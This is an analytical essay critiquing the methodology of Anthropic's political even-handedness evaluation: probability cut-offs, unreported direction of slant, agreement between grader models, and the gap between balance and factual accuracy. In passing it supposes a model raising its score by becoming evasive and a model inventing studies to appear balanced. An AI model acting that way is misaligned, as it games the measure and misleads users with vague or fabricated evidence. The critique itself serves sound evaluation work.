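Anthropic's grader assigns each pair a probability for "similarly helpful", but the published score converts that probability into a category. A pair counts as even-handed if the probability exceeds 0.5, according to the test's technical notes, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*.

Suppose the grader gives this option a probability of 0.55 on every pair from one model and 0.95 on every pair from another. Both models score 100%. If the first model's probabilities fell to 0.45, its score would drop to zero, although its answers would have changed very little. Publishing the average probability next to the percentage would show how large these differences are.

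The score also doesn't show the direction of the slant. At 94%, a model fails 81 of the 1,350 pairs. The score would be the same whether it favoured the left in 41 of them and the right in 40, or the left in all 81. The grader chooses which answer is better, so its choices record the direction. For anyone worried about political slant, the split between left and right may well be the most important number in the test.

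For opposing perspectives, the cut-off applies to the combined probability of ratings 4 and 5. This can mix balance with vagueness, because a rating of 5 describes an answer so hedged that its position is barely detectable. A model could raise its score by discussing the other side's arguments properly or by becoming evasive.

The cut-off affects the results here too. When Anthropic compared Claude's grades with GPT-5's, it lowered Claude's cut-off for this criterion to 0.1 so that the two matched more closely. GPT-5 presumably found opposing perspectives in more answers, so the published percentages might have been higher with GPT-5 as the grader.

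### Where the graders disagree

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair was even-handed. However, both rated most pairs even-handed, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.55. The two figures imply that they would have agreed on about 82% of pairs by chance. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed more closely with Sonnet, at 94% and a kappa of 0.76, but two models from one company may make the same errors.

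Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports in its appendix that the graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude marked as uneven. In some of these pairs, one answer was polite and neutral but only noted that the issue was complex, without doing what the user asked. In others, both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive.

Claude's reading seems closer to what the test is meant to measure. If one user gets a full argument and another gets a remark that the issue is complex, the model hasn't treated them equally. But the disagreement shows that "similarly helpful" leaves the grader to decide how much vagueness and persuasiveness should count.

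Anthropic replies that the overall results don't depend strongly on the grader. The scores that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the models correlated at 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.76 for opposing perspectives and 0.82 for refusals. This is somewhat reassuring, but a high correlation is fairly easy to get with only six models when one scored far below the rest. The correlations don't establish whether Gemini's 97% is really better than Sonnet's 94%, and Anthropic treats those two scores as similar.

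Anthropic also notes that human raters were less consistent than the models, agreeing only 85% of the time in a similar comparison. It concedes that other graders might give different scores. In April 2026, it said it was working with three outside organisations on a broader review of how its models handle political conversations and freedom of expression.

### Equal treatment is not accuracy

Two answers can help opposite sides equally and both be wrong. Suppose one user asks for evidence that the driving charge would reduce traffic and another asks for evidence that it would increase traffic. If nearly all studies of similar charges found a reduction, a model that reported them accurately would give the first user much more evidence. A grader looking for equal evidence could mark that pair of answers as uneven, but might pass a model that invented a few studies for the second user. Axios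 mentions research in which models that focused on factual accuracy appeared politically biased when the facts favoured one side.

Anthropic lists factual accuracy among its aims for Claude, and says Claude should try to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Its grading criteria also mention accuracy for explanations and analysis, and "reputable statistics" for arguments. OpenAI counts coverage as asymmetric only when a question has more than one legitimate viewpoint, and doesn't count factual disagreement with the user as invalidation.

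These exceptions are sensible, but they leave the grader to decide which questions are settled, and that decision can also be slanted. If a grader wrongly treats the effect of the charge on shops as settled, it won't flag an answer that mentions only one side of the debate.

A researcher can separate accuracy from slant by having someone check each answer's factual claims against sources before anyone rates its slant. The ratings will then show whether an accurate answer still favours one side through what it selects and stresses. If a city's study of a policy predicts cleaner air and some loss of trade, an answer that mentions only the cleaner air may be entirely accurate and still slanted.
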